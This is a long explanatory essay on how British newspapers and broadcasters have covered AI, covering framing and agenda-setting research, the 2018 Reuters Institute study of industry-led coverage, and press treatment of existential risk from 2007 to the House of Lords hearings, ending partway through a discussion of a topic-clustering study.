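# British press coverage of AI: from industry announcements to the Bletchley summit and after

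## What has to be known about news framing and the British press?

British press coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) means the reporting and comment on AI in the United Kingdom's newspapers, news websites and broadcasters. *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen and Nielsen for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, found that most of this coverage in 2018 concerned what companies were launching or announcing. By the spring of 2023, national newspapers were asking whether AI could end humanity. *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’* (Roe and Perkins, 2023) collected British headlines from the first five months of that year, including one with a warning of "annihilation" from the entrepreneur Elon Musk. That autumn, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

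The contrast is real but less sharp than it looks. The headline with Musk's warning was also about a product, TruthGPT, which Musk was proposing as an alternative to the chatbot ChatGPT, so it combined company news with talk of extinction. Much of the argument about British coverage is about whether 2023 broke with the industry-led reporting of 2018 or continued it with a more alarming subject. To follow that argument, a reader needs some terms from media research.

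### Pegs, sources and frames

Suppose a London company announces that its software reads breast scans as accurately as a radiologist, and a newspaper runs a story quoting the company's chief executive. The announcement is the news peg, the event or release that prompts an article. The chief executive is a source, meaning a person, organisation or document that supplies information or quotations. Pegs and sources should be counted separately, because an article prompted by a product launch may quote only the product's critics.

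Framing is selecting and stressing some aspects of an issue so that people understand it as one kind of problem rather than another. *Framing* (Entman, 1993), the usual reference, lists four things a frame can do: define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. A frame need not do all four. In the scan story, a reporter might define the problem as a shortage of radiologists, with the software as its remedy. Another reporter with the same facts might ask whether the software works equally well for women of every ethnic background. The problem is then discrimination, and the remedy may be a regulator.

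Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which wording alone changed which option most subjects chose. Subjects were told about a disease expected to kill 600 people. They could choose a programme that would save 200 people for certain, or a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one, and 72% took the certain option. When the experimenters described the same option as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% took it.

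Newspaper readers are in a less controlled setting than those subjects. They bring their own beliefs and may skip the article, so Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not establish that it influenced anybody. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a frame. In *Framing Theory*, de Vreese and Lecheler note that most scholars do not share a single definition, so the "frames" reported in two studies may be different things.

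### Who sets the agenda?

Agenda-setting is the influence of news on which issues people think are important. Researchers usually rank issues by how much coverage each gets, rank them again by how many people name each one as the country's most important problem, and correlate the two lists. A correlation of +1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation. McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, reports that the great majority of such comparisons give +0.50 or more. A British study of the 1990s found a correlation of +0.54 between coverage of international affairs in The Times and public concern about them.

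A correlation of this kind does not prove that coverage causes public concern, since a war will raise both whatever editors do. Laboratory experiments, which McCombs also cites, help to rule out that explanation. The effect is strongest among people who find a topic relevant and feel unsure about it. In one set of results, the correlation with newspapers' agendas was +0.68 for these people and +0.29 for people with little need of guidance. Readers who first encountered ChatGPT in early 2023 plausibly included many who found AI relevant and felt unsure about it, though this is a guess.

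An agenda-setting study of British AI coverage would test whether the growing number of AI headlines in early 2023 led more people to name AI as a national concern. Roe and Perkins used agenda-setting theory to interpret the headlines they studied, but they collected no opinion data, so they could document what newspapers emphasised but not whether it affected public concern.

Powerful institutions can also influence the newsroom. Indexing is the tendency of journalists to keep the topics and range of views in the news close to those of the powerful institutions they report on. The American political scientist Bennett proposed it as a hypothesis about government in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), arguing that journalists include about as wide a range of opinion as mainstream politicians are voicing at the time. Bennett examined the hypothesis using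 four years of New York Times coverage of American funding for the Nicaraguan contras. He also recalled that the television anchor Tom Brokaw, when pressed at a breakfast about El Salvador's disappearance from the news, asked what the media were supposed to do once Congress had fallen silent.

Bennett applied the idea to leading news organisations and to everyday policy coverage more than elections. He also acknowledged that outsiders do get into the news, though often as protesters or lawbreakers. Applying the idea to British AI coverage means extending it from American to British politics and from governments to companies. Nielsen has already extended it to companies in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, which describes the British articles of 2018 as "indexed" to industry products and announcements.

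A British example would be a newspaper that covers the risk of human extinction from AI seriously once ministers and the heads of AI companies have begun to discuss it, and drops the subject when they do. Alternatively, newspapers may have raised the alarm and ministers responded. Both explanations predict frightening headlines and worried politicians in the same spring, so only the week-by-week order of events can help to tell them apart.

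### Counting articles and reading them closely

Most of the figures on British AI coverage come from content analysis, the counting of features across many articles by fixed rules. A coder might record the event that prompted each article and the employer of each person quoted. With a decent sample, researchers can measure how common a feature is and compare outlets or years. The counts cannot show why an editor chose a story or what readers made of it. Entman objected that coders often add up positive and negative remarks as though all weighed the same, so that a warning across the front page counts for no more than a reassurance in the last paragraph.

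Critical discourse analysis is the close reading of a few texts to see how their language expresses and supports power. For example, an analyst might point out that the sentence "AI is coming for your job" makes AI the subject and leaves out the employer who would make the redundancies. A count of positive and negative words would miss this. However, a close reading of a few texts does not show that British newspapers generally write this way.

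In *Critical Discourse Analysis*, van Dijk (2015) insists that the approach is a perspective that can draw on many methods. He is open about its politics, calling it "discourse study with an attitude" whose practitioners set out to expose and challenge social inequality. This stance is no reason to dismiss a reading, since anyone can check the quoted words, but a scholar who expects to find domination may pick the articles that display it. In *Picking the right cherries?*, Baker and Levon (2015) compared quantitative and qualitative methods by having two analysts work independently, one with each method, on similar sets of newspaper articles about men.

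Some research falls between the two approaches. Roe and Perkins started without a fixed list of themes. They read 671 headlines, developed themes from them and then counted how many headlines belonged to each. Headlines are written to attract attention and sometimes mislead readers about the article, so the share of headlines on a theme can't be treated as the share of articles on it. The 2018 figures describe whole articles, so comparing them with Roe and Perkins's figures can't show how much coverage changed.

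### The outlets

British newspapers are traditionally either broadsheets, which are large-format papers with a reputation for serious news, or tabloids, which are smaller, brisker and more sensational. The names no longer reliably indicate paper size, since The Times and The Guardian now print in compact formats and The Independent has had no print edition since 2016. Newspapers are allowed to take sides in politics, and most do.

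The table lists the outlets the two studies covered. Its list for the 2018 sample comes from *Making Robots Public* (2019), a notice from Wolfson College, Cambridge, for a talk by Brennen. For the six titles in the 2023 sample, the table gives the political leanings that Roe and Perkins took from a 2017 survey of how left-wing or right-wing people considered each paper.

| Outlet | Kind | Leaning | Brennen and Nielsen | Roe and Perkins |
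|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Telegraph | Broadsheet | Right | Yes | Yes |
| The Guardian | Broadsheet tradition | Left | Yes | Yes |
| Daily Mail and MailOnline | Mid-market tabloid and website | Right | Yes | Yes |
| The Times | Broadsheet tradition | Right | No | Yes |
| The Independent | Online only | Centre or apolitical | No | Yes |
| Daily Star | Tabloid | Centre or apolitical | No | Yes |
| BBC | Public broadcaster | Duty of impartiality | Yes | Not listed separately |
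| HuffPost | Online only | Left | Yes | Not listed separately |
| Wired UK | Technology magazine | No party leaning | Yes | Not listed separately |

Only three news brands are named in both samples, which is another reason to be cautious about before-and-after claims. The Sun, the Daily Mirror and the Financial Times are not listed separately in either sample.

Figures for the Daily Mail need particular care because MailOnline grew up with a largely separate newsroom, a big readership abroad and far more stories than any printed paper could hold. Roe and Perkins filed both under one name, so a figure for "the Daily Mail" may mostly describe the website and is a poor guide to what a buyer of the printed paper saw.

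The BBC works under different rules. Its main income is the licence fee, which households pay to watch live television or use its streaming service. Its Royal Charter and the broadcasting rules oblige it to treat controversial subjects with due impartiality, and it runs no editorials and backs no party. Even so, its editors have to judge how much weight to give each side when scientists disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction.

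Findings about "the British press" mostly describe national newsrooms, because the research barely covers regional papers such as the Manchester Evening News and The Scotsman. Roe and Perkins found that these papers ran fewer AI stories than the big nationals, and they grouped every outlet with fewer than 20 articles as "other".

Many of those newsrooms have lost specialists. Brennen placed AI reporting against a background of economic disruption and cuts to science and technology journalism in *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), the Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the Reuters Institute study. Such cuts can favour companies. A company's press release arrives ready to use, with a claim, a quotation and often a picture. An experienced science correspondent knows which researcher will dispute the claim, but a general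 reporter on deadline with other stories to file has to find that person and may not know that a dispute exists. Bennett describes a similar exchange in political reporting, where officials supply cheap, well-made material to journalists who have space to fill. This explanation of British AI coverage is plausible, but the study did not test it, because Brennen's team analysed articles rather than staffing levels.

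### The words for AI risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would not qualify. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It might lead to an existential catastrophe, but the two terms are not interchangeable. People could lose control of a system that does limited damage, or use a system they fully control to make a catastrophic weapon.

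Present harms are damage that AI already does or could soon do, such as discrimination, fraud, disinformation and job loss. For years these were British politicians' main concern about AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) dates warnings of catastrophe by Stephen Hawking and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom to 2014, but shows that Parliament and regulators concentrated on bias, privacy and transparency. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and judged the real risks "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Critics of the later coverage fear that extinction stories draw attention away from such problems. Nielsen attributes this view to the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes of an "AI panic".

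Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, so the systems it covers change every few months. The British government chose it as the scope of the 2023 summit. This framing focused on the newest models from a handful of companies and largely left out older and narrower tools, such as software that sifts job applications. Entman observes that once a term is widely accepted, people who use a different one risk sounding less credible. Journalists who adopted the term "frontier AI" also adopted some of the government's selection of which systems to focus on.

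### Governments and events

The dates for the three prime ministers come from the government's biographies, *The Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP*, *The Rt Hon Sir Keir Starmer KCB KC MP* and *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP*.

- April 2018: under Theresa May's Conservative government, the House of Lords committee publishes its report on AI and proposes a global summit in London.
- 13 December 2018: the Reuters Institute's study of British AI coverage appears.
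- 25 October 2022: Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, becomes Prime Minister.
- 30 November 2022: the American company OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- 29 March 2023: the Sunak government publishes a white paper on a "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation.
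- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, releases a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, with the heads of leading AI companies among the signatories.
- 1 and 2 November 2023: governments, companies and researchers meet at Bletchley Park, and Britain launches its AI Safety Institute to test advanced models.
- 5 July 2024: Keir Starmer becomes Prime Minister after Labour wins the general election.
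- January 2025: the Starmer government publishes the AI Opportunities Action Plan.
- February 2025: the government renames the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- 20 July 2026: Andy Burnham, previously Mayor of Greater Manchester, succeeds Starmer as Prime Minister, four days after winning the Labour leadership.

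## What did the Reuters Institute find in 2018?

The Reuters Institute's factsheet of December 2018 is the closest thing to a baseline for British AI coverage before ChatGPT. Brennen and Nielsen wrote it with Philip Howard of the Oxford Internet Institute. They found that companies prompted most news articles about AI and supplied more of the sources than any other group. From a closer reading of the articles, they also argued that journalists often repeated companies' claims without questioning them. The researchers used counts for the first two findings but relied on their own judgement for the third, and some summaries of the factsheet have not made this difference clear.

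### The sample and the coding

The team analysed 760 articles from the first eight months of 2018 in the BBC, The Guardian, HuffPost, MailOnline, The Telegraph and Wired UK. They could compare left-leaning titles with right-leaning ones, and the sample also included a public broadcaster, an online-only site and a specialist magazine. Wired UK is a slightly odd choice alongside the other five, since people read it to learn about new technology and would expect plenty of product news.

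The researchers found articles by searching for four phrases associated with AI. Such a search misses relevant articles that don't use those phrases, such as a story about a council's faulty benefits software in which the reporter calls it "the computer system" throughout. But a company launching a gadget in 2018 had good reason to put "artificial intelligence" in the first line of its press release. The search therefore probably caught product news more reliably than news of AI going wrong, though it is hard to say by how much.

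The researchers then recorded what had prompted the articles, whom the journalists quoted and which themes came up. Their figure for what prompted the articles covers only the 419 of the 760 items that they classed as news articles. That restriction makes sense, because a column doesn't need a news event to prompt it.

The table gives the main counts. The shares for academia and government follow from the ratios the researchers reported, so they are approximate.

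| What the researchers counted | Reported figure | Out of | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles with an industry peg | Nearly 60% | 419 news articles | 250 articles |
| Sources from industry | 33% | All unique sources | 1 source in 3 |
| Sources from academia | Just over half industry's share | All unique sources | 17% |
| Sources from government | A sixth of industry's share | All unique sources | 5 or 6% |
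| Articles mentioning Elon Musk | 88 | 760 articles | 12% |
| Paid-for articles | 17 | 760 articles | 2% |

### What companies contributed

The 250 or so articles with an industry peg covered an odd mix of subjects. In its press release, the Oxford Internet Institute mentioned smartphones, running shoes, sex robots and brain preservation, and said the outlets also regularly covered promotional events, start-ups, buyouts, investments and conferences. The overall percentage combines product stories and business stories, which call for different reporting. A business journalist covering a buyout will want to know whether the buyer paid too much, while a gadget reviewer may only want to know whether the running shoes are any good.

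The press release also gave the figure as nearly 60% of "articles", although the researchers had calculated it for news articles only. Applying 60% to the full sample gives about 456 industry-pegged articles, but the actual number was 250, about a third of the sample.

A second error in the press release changed the meaning of the source figure. Brennen's team had found that 33% of unique sources came from industry, but the press release reported that a third of articles were based on industry sources. *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry*, published on a trade site for journalists, repeated the error. The two proportions can be very different. If ten articles each quote one chief executive, one professor and one campaigner, a third of the sources are from industry, but all ten articles have an industry source, and none is necessarily based on what the executive said.

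Industry was the largest group of sources but not a majority. Academia and government together supplied a little under a quarter, and everyone else about 45%. Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior figures, whose jobs include promoting their companies. Counting unique sources also doesn't measure how much space each one got, so a chief executive quoted for five paragraphs counts the same as a sceptic quoted in one line at the end. The boundary between industry and academia was blurred too, because by 2018 several prominent AI professors also worked for technology companies.

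The Guardian was the exception to the industry-led pattern. Because the study covered only six outlets, one exception is a good reason to treat the averages as describing the sample rather than every British newsroom.

Musk complicates the idea that company sources always bring good news, because he ran technology companies but was also well known for warning that AI could be dangerous. A journalist who quoted one of those warnings was relying on an industry figure for an alarming story. More than half of the 88 articles that mentioned him appeared on MailOnline. This may reflect its editors' interest in Musk, or just the size of its output, since the site publishes far more than the others. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the share of AI articles that mention Musk on MailOnline with the share elsewhere.

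The clearest case of commercial influence is the paid-for articles, of which there were only 17. The European Journalism Observatory's headline for its summary of the factsheet, *How News About AI Is Really Just Marketing For The Tech Industry*, went further than the evidence, because almost all of the coverage was editorial work that no company had bought. If that coverage resembled marketing, it was because of journalists' own choices of story and source, which is arguably more worrying for a newspaper than a handful of sponsored pages.

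### A story that arrives finished

An IBM event illustrates how those choices get made. In June 2018 the company invited journalists in San Francisco to watch a computer system called Project Debater argue against two experienced human debaters. The first debate was about whether governments should subsidise space exploration, and the second was about whether to expand telemedicine, in which doctors treat patients at a distance. Each side made an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing statement, and the audience voted on how they had done.

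IBM gave reporters a date, a contest between human and machine, a result, something to photograph, and researchers to explain it, which was nearly everything they needed for a story. A report on how insurers were using prediction software might have taken weeks of requests and refusals and produced no picture. IBM could get coverage without paying for it or asking for praise, because it had made one story about AI much easier to write than the others.

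The resulting articles could still be accurate. The journalists saw the system perform, which most press releases don't allow, and they were free to describe its weaker moments. But IBM had chosen the format, which gave it a large say in what would count as success. The event did not show how often the system had failed in rehearsal or what a customer would use it for.

Brennen's team also found outlets reporting patents as if they were products. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, and companies patent many ideas that they never build, sometimes just to keep them from competitors. Readers could therefore come away thinking that a machine existed when the company had only a drawing and a legal claim.

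To prevent this sort of mistake, Brennen advised journalists to ask how a system works, what makes it "artificial intelligence", what it can do today and what remains hypothetical. The last two questions would have been enough to distinguish the patents from the products. Brennen also told reporters to avoid "canned" quotations from press releases or other news articles, and to develop a wider range of sources, including engineers, computer scientists, social scientists, activists, regulators and politicians.

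This is sensible, but it is hardest for newsrooms that have lost their specialists. Even so, reporters don't need expertise to ask whether something exists yet, and a story about a patent can usually wait until somebody has replied.

### AI as the answer to everything

The outlets often presented AI as a suitable and competent solution to public problems ranging from cancer and renewable energy to coffee delivery. According to the press release, journalists and commentators rarely asked whether AI was the best way to deal with these problems. In Entman's terms, the articles presented a remedy along with the problem. For example, a story about software that reads breast scans might mention that hospitals are short of radiologists without considering whether the NHS should train more.

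Brennen accepted that AI might well have the massive influence that the coverage predicted. But he said people were still arguing about whether and how it would do so, and he complained that outlets "don't always do justice to those ongoing debates". So an article that turned out to be right about AI could still have been poor journalism in 2018 if it had presented an open question as settled.

In 2020 the same three researchers developed this point in *What to expect when you're expecting robots*. They drew on the sociology of expectations, which studies how claims about the future affect what people do now. If enough people expect software to replace radiologists, for example, investors may fund companies that make it and medical students may choose another speciality before anyone knows whether the prediction is true. The researchers argued that news media shape and amplify such expectations,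 and used critical discourse analysis to study how they do so.

One of the two techniques the Reuters Institute identified is the choice of sources. A chief executive who is raising money has good reason to talk about what a product will do in ten years, while an engineer working on it might prefer to talk about what it can't yet do. Both may be honest, but a newspaper that keeps quoting the executive will tell its readers more about what the product might do and less about what it does now. Readers can't check the prediction, and by the time it fails the reporter has probably moved on.

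The other technique is comparison. A headline saying that a program has beaten doctors, for instance, uses a score on a narrow test to compare the program with a whole profession. The doctors in the test may have spent an afternoon sorting images, without talking to patients or deciding on treatment. Even when the program's score is accurate, the comparison can suggest that the program can do a doctor's job.

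The researchers argued that the outlets used these techniques to create the expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence usually means a single system that can do most intellectual tasks as well as a person. The expectation is "pseudo" because no single article needs to claim that such a system exists. One article describes a program that reads scans, another a program that manages wind farms and a third a program that sends out coffee, and all three use the term "AI". A reader who combines them gets the impression of a collection of technologies that can solve nearly any problem, even though the program that reads scans could not manage a wind farm.

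David Reid, a professor of artificial intelligence at Liverpool Hope University, later made a similar complaint to the BBC. He said that the media treat AI as "a single entity", which it is not, and rated their reporting about two out of ten. Nielsen quoted the complaint in 2024 when looking back on the research.

General-purpose models can now handle a very wide range of tasks, so the expectation that AI could solve nearly any problem looks less foolish than it did in 2020. It was still a poor description of the products that newspapers were writing about in 2018. The expectation may also have made later warnings easier to believe, since people who hold it have less reason to doubt that AI could cause an enormous problem. This is speculation, because the researchers analysed news content and did not ask readers, investors or ministers what they expected.

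### A private matter or a public one?

The factsheet's strongest claim is that the coverage presented AI as a private commercial concern and so undercut the role of public action. The reasoning is roughly that when a company launches a product and its chief executive explains it, the obvious questions are whether it works and whether people will buy it. Other people would ask whether a hospital should use it, who is liable when it fails and what Parliament should do, but the article mostly leaves those people out. After enough articles like this, readers come to think of AI as something that companies make and customers choose, and a minister who proposes to regulate it seems to be interfering in a private matter.

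The news pegs and the ratio of six industry sources to every government source support the first half of this argument. The second half is about how readers reacted, which the researchers did not test. Some readers may have reacted in the opposite way, since repeated excited coverage of product launches can make people suspicious, and suspicion is a common reason for wanting regulation.

Another possible explanation is that most AI development was commercial. If companies were building the products, buying the start-ups and hiring the researchers, a newspaper that wrote mostly about companies was describing the field accurately. The factsheet has no benchmark for judging this, such as the share of AI news that ought to have come from industry, or how much reporting on cars or phones depended on launches and executives. Without such a comparison, the 60% figure could be a sign of industry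 capture or normal for technology news.

I don't think the reply disposes of the argument, though.

A reporter who starts from a product launch can still call a regulator, since who builds a technology is a separate question from who has to live with it. Reporters also had public business to cover, including the House of Lords committee's report on AI, which was published in April 2018, in the middle of the period the researchers studied.

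Quoting more government sources would not necessarily have brought more scrutiny. Theresa May's government was promoting the AI industry, and in the same month it announced a "sector deal" of public and private money worth almost £1 billion. A minister quoted on that deal would have counted as a government source but would have talked about AI much as a chief executive did. Regulators, opposition politicians and people affected by automated decisions would have done more to make AI a matter of public debate.

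Right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics, including discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy. Brennen's team called this difference in emphasis politicisation, but did not mean a dispute between political parties. Readers of The Telegraph might learn about AI as a contest between national economies and readers of The Guardian as a source of unfair decisions, and neither group would necessarily notice the difference. The comparison covers very few titles, so the difference may reflect the habits of particular newsrooms as much as their politics. Human extinction was not the characteristic theme of either side.

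### How far the findings reach

The factsheet covers six outlets over eight months, so it can't show whether coverage was becoming more or less dependent on industry. Other research makes it less likely that the period was unusual. Nielsen cites a Canadian study that found technology news was "techno-optimistic" and treated AI more as business than as science. He also cites Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, who reviewed 30 studies and reported "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in most of the research. As Nielsen points out, these studies generally predate the boom in coverage of generative AI, which produces text and images, so they can't show whether industry still led the news after ChatGPT.

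Articles with an industry peg can also be critical. In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that telephoned a hair salon and booked an appointment in a convincingly human voice. Critics objected that this was deceptive because the person answering didn't know the caller was a machine. An article about that objection would count as industry-led because a product demonstration prompted it, but it would not be promotional. The 60% figure alone therefore does not show the tone of British coverage.

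Brennen's team found that most articles were routine. Their 2018 factsheet does not support the statement in *Dream machine* (2026) that researchers analysing media coverage have noted "a profound tendency toward apocalyptic framing", with stories leaping from practical concerns to killer robots and extinction, though other research may. The team did mention the complaint that journalists dwell on existential threats, but they attributed it to a few pieces in The Guardian. Even if all 88 articles that mentioned Musk had repeated a warning of catastrophe, they made up only 12% of the sample.

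The confusion could easily have arisen because *Dream machine* and Nielsen's 2024 article both cite the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who called media coverage of AI "sensationalised crap", and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has written about "AI panic". *Dream machine* uses them to support its description. Nielsen agrees that some journalism fits their descriptions, but argues that the research as a whole shows coverage to be industry-led, generally positive and often uncritical. A reader who stopped after the first few paragraphs of his article would think he had concluded nearly the opposite.

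Some of the disagreement may also come from the word "sensationalised". People tend to hear it as a complaint about frightening stories, but an article that presents a patent as a working machine is sensational too, though companies are unlikely to complain about it. Computer scientists who remember stories about killer robots and media researchers who count product launches can both be right about what they have seen. The frightening articles are easier to remember, and witnesses complained to the House of Lords committee about alarmist reporting around the same time. Silicon Republic's *Should we believe the hype?*, an early response to the factsheet, got the emphasis about right. It opened with killer robots, then moved on to where news about AI was coming from.

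## How did British papers treat existential risk before ChatGPT?

British newspapers were connecting AI with existential risk by 2007, but they rarely did so over the next fifteen years. For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, the language researcher Brigitte Nerlich (2023) searched the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for the phrase "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The search returned over 2,000 English-language articles worldwide since 2005, including about 200 from British newspapers. That averages roughly one British article a month, which overstates the earlier coverage because the 200 include a surge of articles in spring 2023. By comparison, the Reuters Institute's researchers collected 760 articles on AI from six outlets over eight months of 2018.

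### Who carried the theme

The earliest British article, in The Daily Telegraph in October 2007, was about *Visions of the Future*, a BBC Four series fronted by the physicist Michio Kaku. Kaku was excited rather than worried, and predicted that people would soon be able to mould nature almost as they wished. The guests included Ray Kurzweil, an American futurist, and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher. Later British articles repeatedly mentioned Bostrom but did not mention Kurzweil again.

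In 2012 Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The centre gave climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology the same prominence as AI, but some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies, after the films in which machines try to exterminate humanity. When The Sunday Times quoted Rees that November, the dangers he described were environmental damage, pandemics and breakdowns in computer networks. Rees and the centre dominated British articles on existential risk for some time, though he was never very pessimistic about AI. In September 2022 The Sunday Telegraph quoted him as saying that human stupidity was the more likely cause of suffering.

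The Independent published a more direct warning on 1 May 2014. Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". The article took the Hollywood film *Transcendence* as its starting point. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* the same year, and in 2016 The Guardian quoted the book's comparison of humanity to small children playing with a bomb.

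Nigel Shadbolt, a British computer scientist, argued in The Guardian in January 2015 that simple programs could become an existential risk if enough of them ran at once, just as Ebola does great damage without being clever. Nerlich describes him as apparently a lone voice in an increasingly alarmist debate.

From 2015 Elon Musk's name appeared more often. He described AI in phrases that fit easily in a headline, such as "biggest existential threat" and "summoning the demon", and he had new ventures to talk about. In December 2015 the Financial Times reported that Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, worried about AI, were joining others in putting $1bn into a non-profit called OpenAI. In July 2017 The Independent quoted Musk as saying that he founded Neuralink, a company that develops connections between brains and computers, because the existential risk was "too high not to". These stories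 were precedents for the TruthGPT headline of 2023, which combined a warning with a product.

In 2020 existential risk was still a subject for specialists. That year the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, which rated "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, as more likely than climate change to cause an existential catastrophe. The Guardian described Ord as one of a tiny number of academics assessing such risks.

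A television series, a research centre, a film, two Musk ventures and several books gave journalists most of their occasions to write about extinction. So these stories, like stories about gadgets, often appeared because somebody had something to launch. This pattern is based on the articles Nerlich chose to describe, and it might be weaker across all 200.

No serving minister appears in Nerlich's account before 2023. Indexing would predict little coverage of a danger that the government was not discussing, but there is also a simpler explanation, which is that editors could decide without a government cue that so remote a danger could wait. In August 2017 The Guardian noted that some people thought AI's destructive potential was vast, but that it also seemed distant. Two months later the Financial Times columnist Anjana Ahuja joked that Musk's demon could certainly play Go, the board game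 that DeepMind's latest program had mastered.

### What the search phrase misses

"Existential risk" is a specialist's term, so a search for it favours specialists. An article that quoted only Musk's "existential threat" or Hawking's "end of the human race", or that used "extinction" or "killer robots" instead, would be missing from the 200. The search probably under-represents tabloids most, since they used philosophers' terms less. The prominence of Bostrom, Rees and Ord may partly reflect the choice of search term.

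The search can also include articles that aren't about existential risk. The Cambridge centre has "existential risk" in its name, so any article on AI that mentioned the centre would count. In February 2018, for example, newspapers covered *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report with contributors from the centre, Bostrom's Oxford institute and OpenAI. It was mainly about how people might use AI for physical, digital and political attacks over the next decade, not about human extinction.

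The true number of British articles about AI and extinction is probably well above 200, and many of those missing from Nerlich's survey may have appeared in the popular press. Nerlich gives no yearly totals for Britain. The upturn from around 2017 is in the worldwide English-language results, and British coverage may have changed differently. The survey is a blog post that, in Nerlich's words, "only scratches the surface". It is a good guide to who was speaking but a less reliable measure of how much readers heard.

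### The argument in the House of Lords

On 10 October 2017 the House of Lords committee on AI asked three journalists whether media coverage was accurate and responsible. According to the House of Lords' notice for the day, *Do we know enough about AI?*, Bostrom and two computer scientists had given evidence an hour earlier.

Rory Cellan-Jones, then the BBC's technology correspondent, was fairly content with media coverage of AI. The House of Lords' *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* records the view that the media were doing a "generally, sensible job, with the occasional bout of alarmism". Cellan-Jones had quickly searched BBC stories one weekend and found about one a day on AI, including one about Chinese peach farmers who had brought in AI experts to help sort their fruit. He was informally checking his own employer's work, but the result matches the Reuters Institute's finding that most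 coverage was routine.

Cellan-Jones also accepted some blame for the hype, having interviewed Hawking three years earlier. British papers had quoted Hawking's warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Cellan-Jones now recalled Hawking saying that AI was likely to kill everyone in 40 or 50 years, but the quotation includes no date and no claim that this was likely. If the interviewer remembered the warning as this much stronger, readers who had seen only a headline may well have done the same.

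Peter McOwan, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, thought that negative stories dominated. He was a witness at the House of Lords session on 19 December 2017, which the Lords announced in *What do the public need to know about AI?* (2017). The questions listed for the session included whether AI researchers were right to fear that "scaremongering" could damage trust in the technology. A few frightening stories may matter more than many dull ones to researchers who depend on public goodwill.

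Neither of the other two journalists was mainly concerned with extinction. Sarah O'Connor, the employment correspondent of the Financial Times, said an article with robots or AI in its headline was guaranteed twice as many clicks, which tempted some organisations to be dramatic. More than half of her readers seemed really worried, particularly about the economy. Andrew Orlowski of The Register, a technology news site, accused journalists of helping to create a "fantasy world" in which AI was far more capable than it was. He also spoke of an "AI panic", which he traced to the threat to middle-class jobs.

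At the BBC, too, the most popular feature of its AI week had been a graphic that let people check whether a robot would take their job. It used data from an Oxford study, which Cellan-Jones summarised as putting more than 40% of jobs potentially at risk within 10 to 20 years. Lord Giddens, a member of the committee, pointed out that the study's figure of 47% came from breaking jobs down into their parts and did not predict how many people would lose their jobs. People who complained about alarmist coverage in 2017 could have meant stories about jobs, so their complaints don't show that extinction was a common subject.

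*AI in the UK*, a House of Lords committee report published in April 2018, concluded that Britain was in a strong position to be among the world leaders in developing AI. That November, the Liberal Democrats' digital spokesperson in the Lords wrote about the report in a PoliticsHome article, *The future of artificial intelligence*. The article opened with Elon Musk's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons, which had become a convenient way to introduce articles on other subjects. It contrasted this warning with Mark Zuckerberg's excitement about AI, then said that the committee had looked beyond such predictions.

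### Do the studies support either side?

Most studies of the period, including the review by Brause and colleagues that Nielsen cites, support Cellan-Jones more than McOwan. A German study, *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022), says earlier research found a positive or ambivalent tone, with no study reporting a particularly negative one. *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage*, from Germany's Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS), describes coverage as optimistic and focused on benefits.

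This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the summaries draw on many of the same studies, several of them American. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) also reports that most studies found positive coverage, but notes that the New York Times was the dominant source of data in the most comprehensive ones. The studies' conclusions are nearly all about quality newspapers, so they can hardly test O'Connor's claim to the Lords that tabloid readers would not get a very subtle view of AI, or of anything else. McOwan could therefore be right about British papers even if he is wrong about the New York Times.

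The Reuters Institute's sample is more relevant because it included MailOnline and began only weeks after McOwan's session. However, its researchers did not score the tone of each article.

Nguyen and Hekman (2022) scored tone in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*. They collected 3,098 articles from January 2010 to May 2021, including 1,249 from The Guardian and the rest from the American outlets the New York Times, Wired and Gizmodo. Their software gave most weight to words that were frequent in one article but uncommon in the rest, then sorted articles with similar vocabularies into 14 clusters. The researchers named each cluster based on its top ten words. Two people also coded 210 articles by hand, and their choice of cluster matched the software's in 90% of cases.

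The clusters that Nguyen and Hekman call frames are closer to topics than to frames in Entman's sense. The top words of one cluster include "car", "driving" and "autonomous". These words show the subject but not whether the reporter thought driverless cars would save lives or cause deaths.

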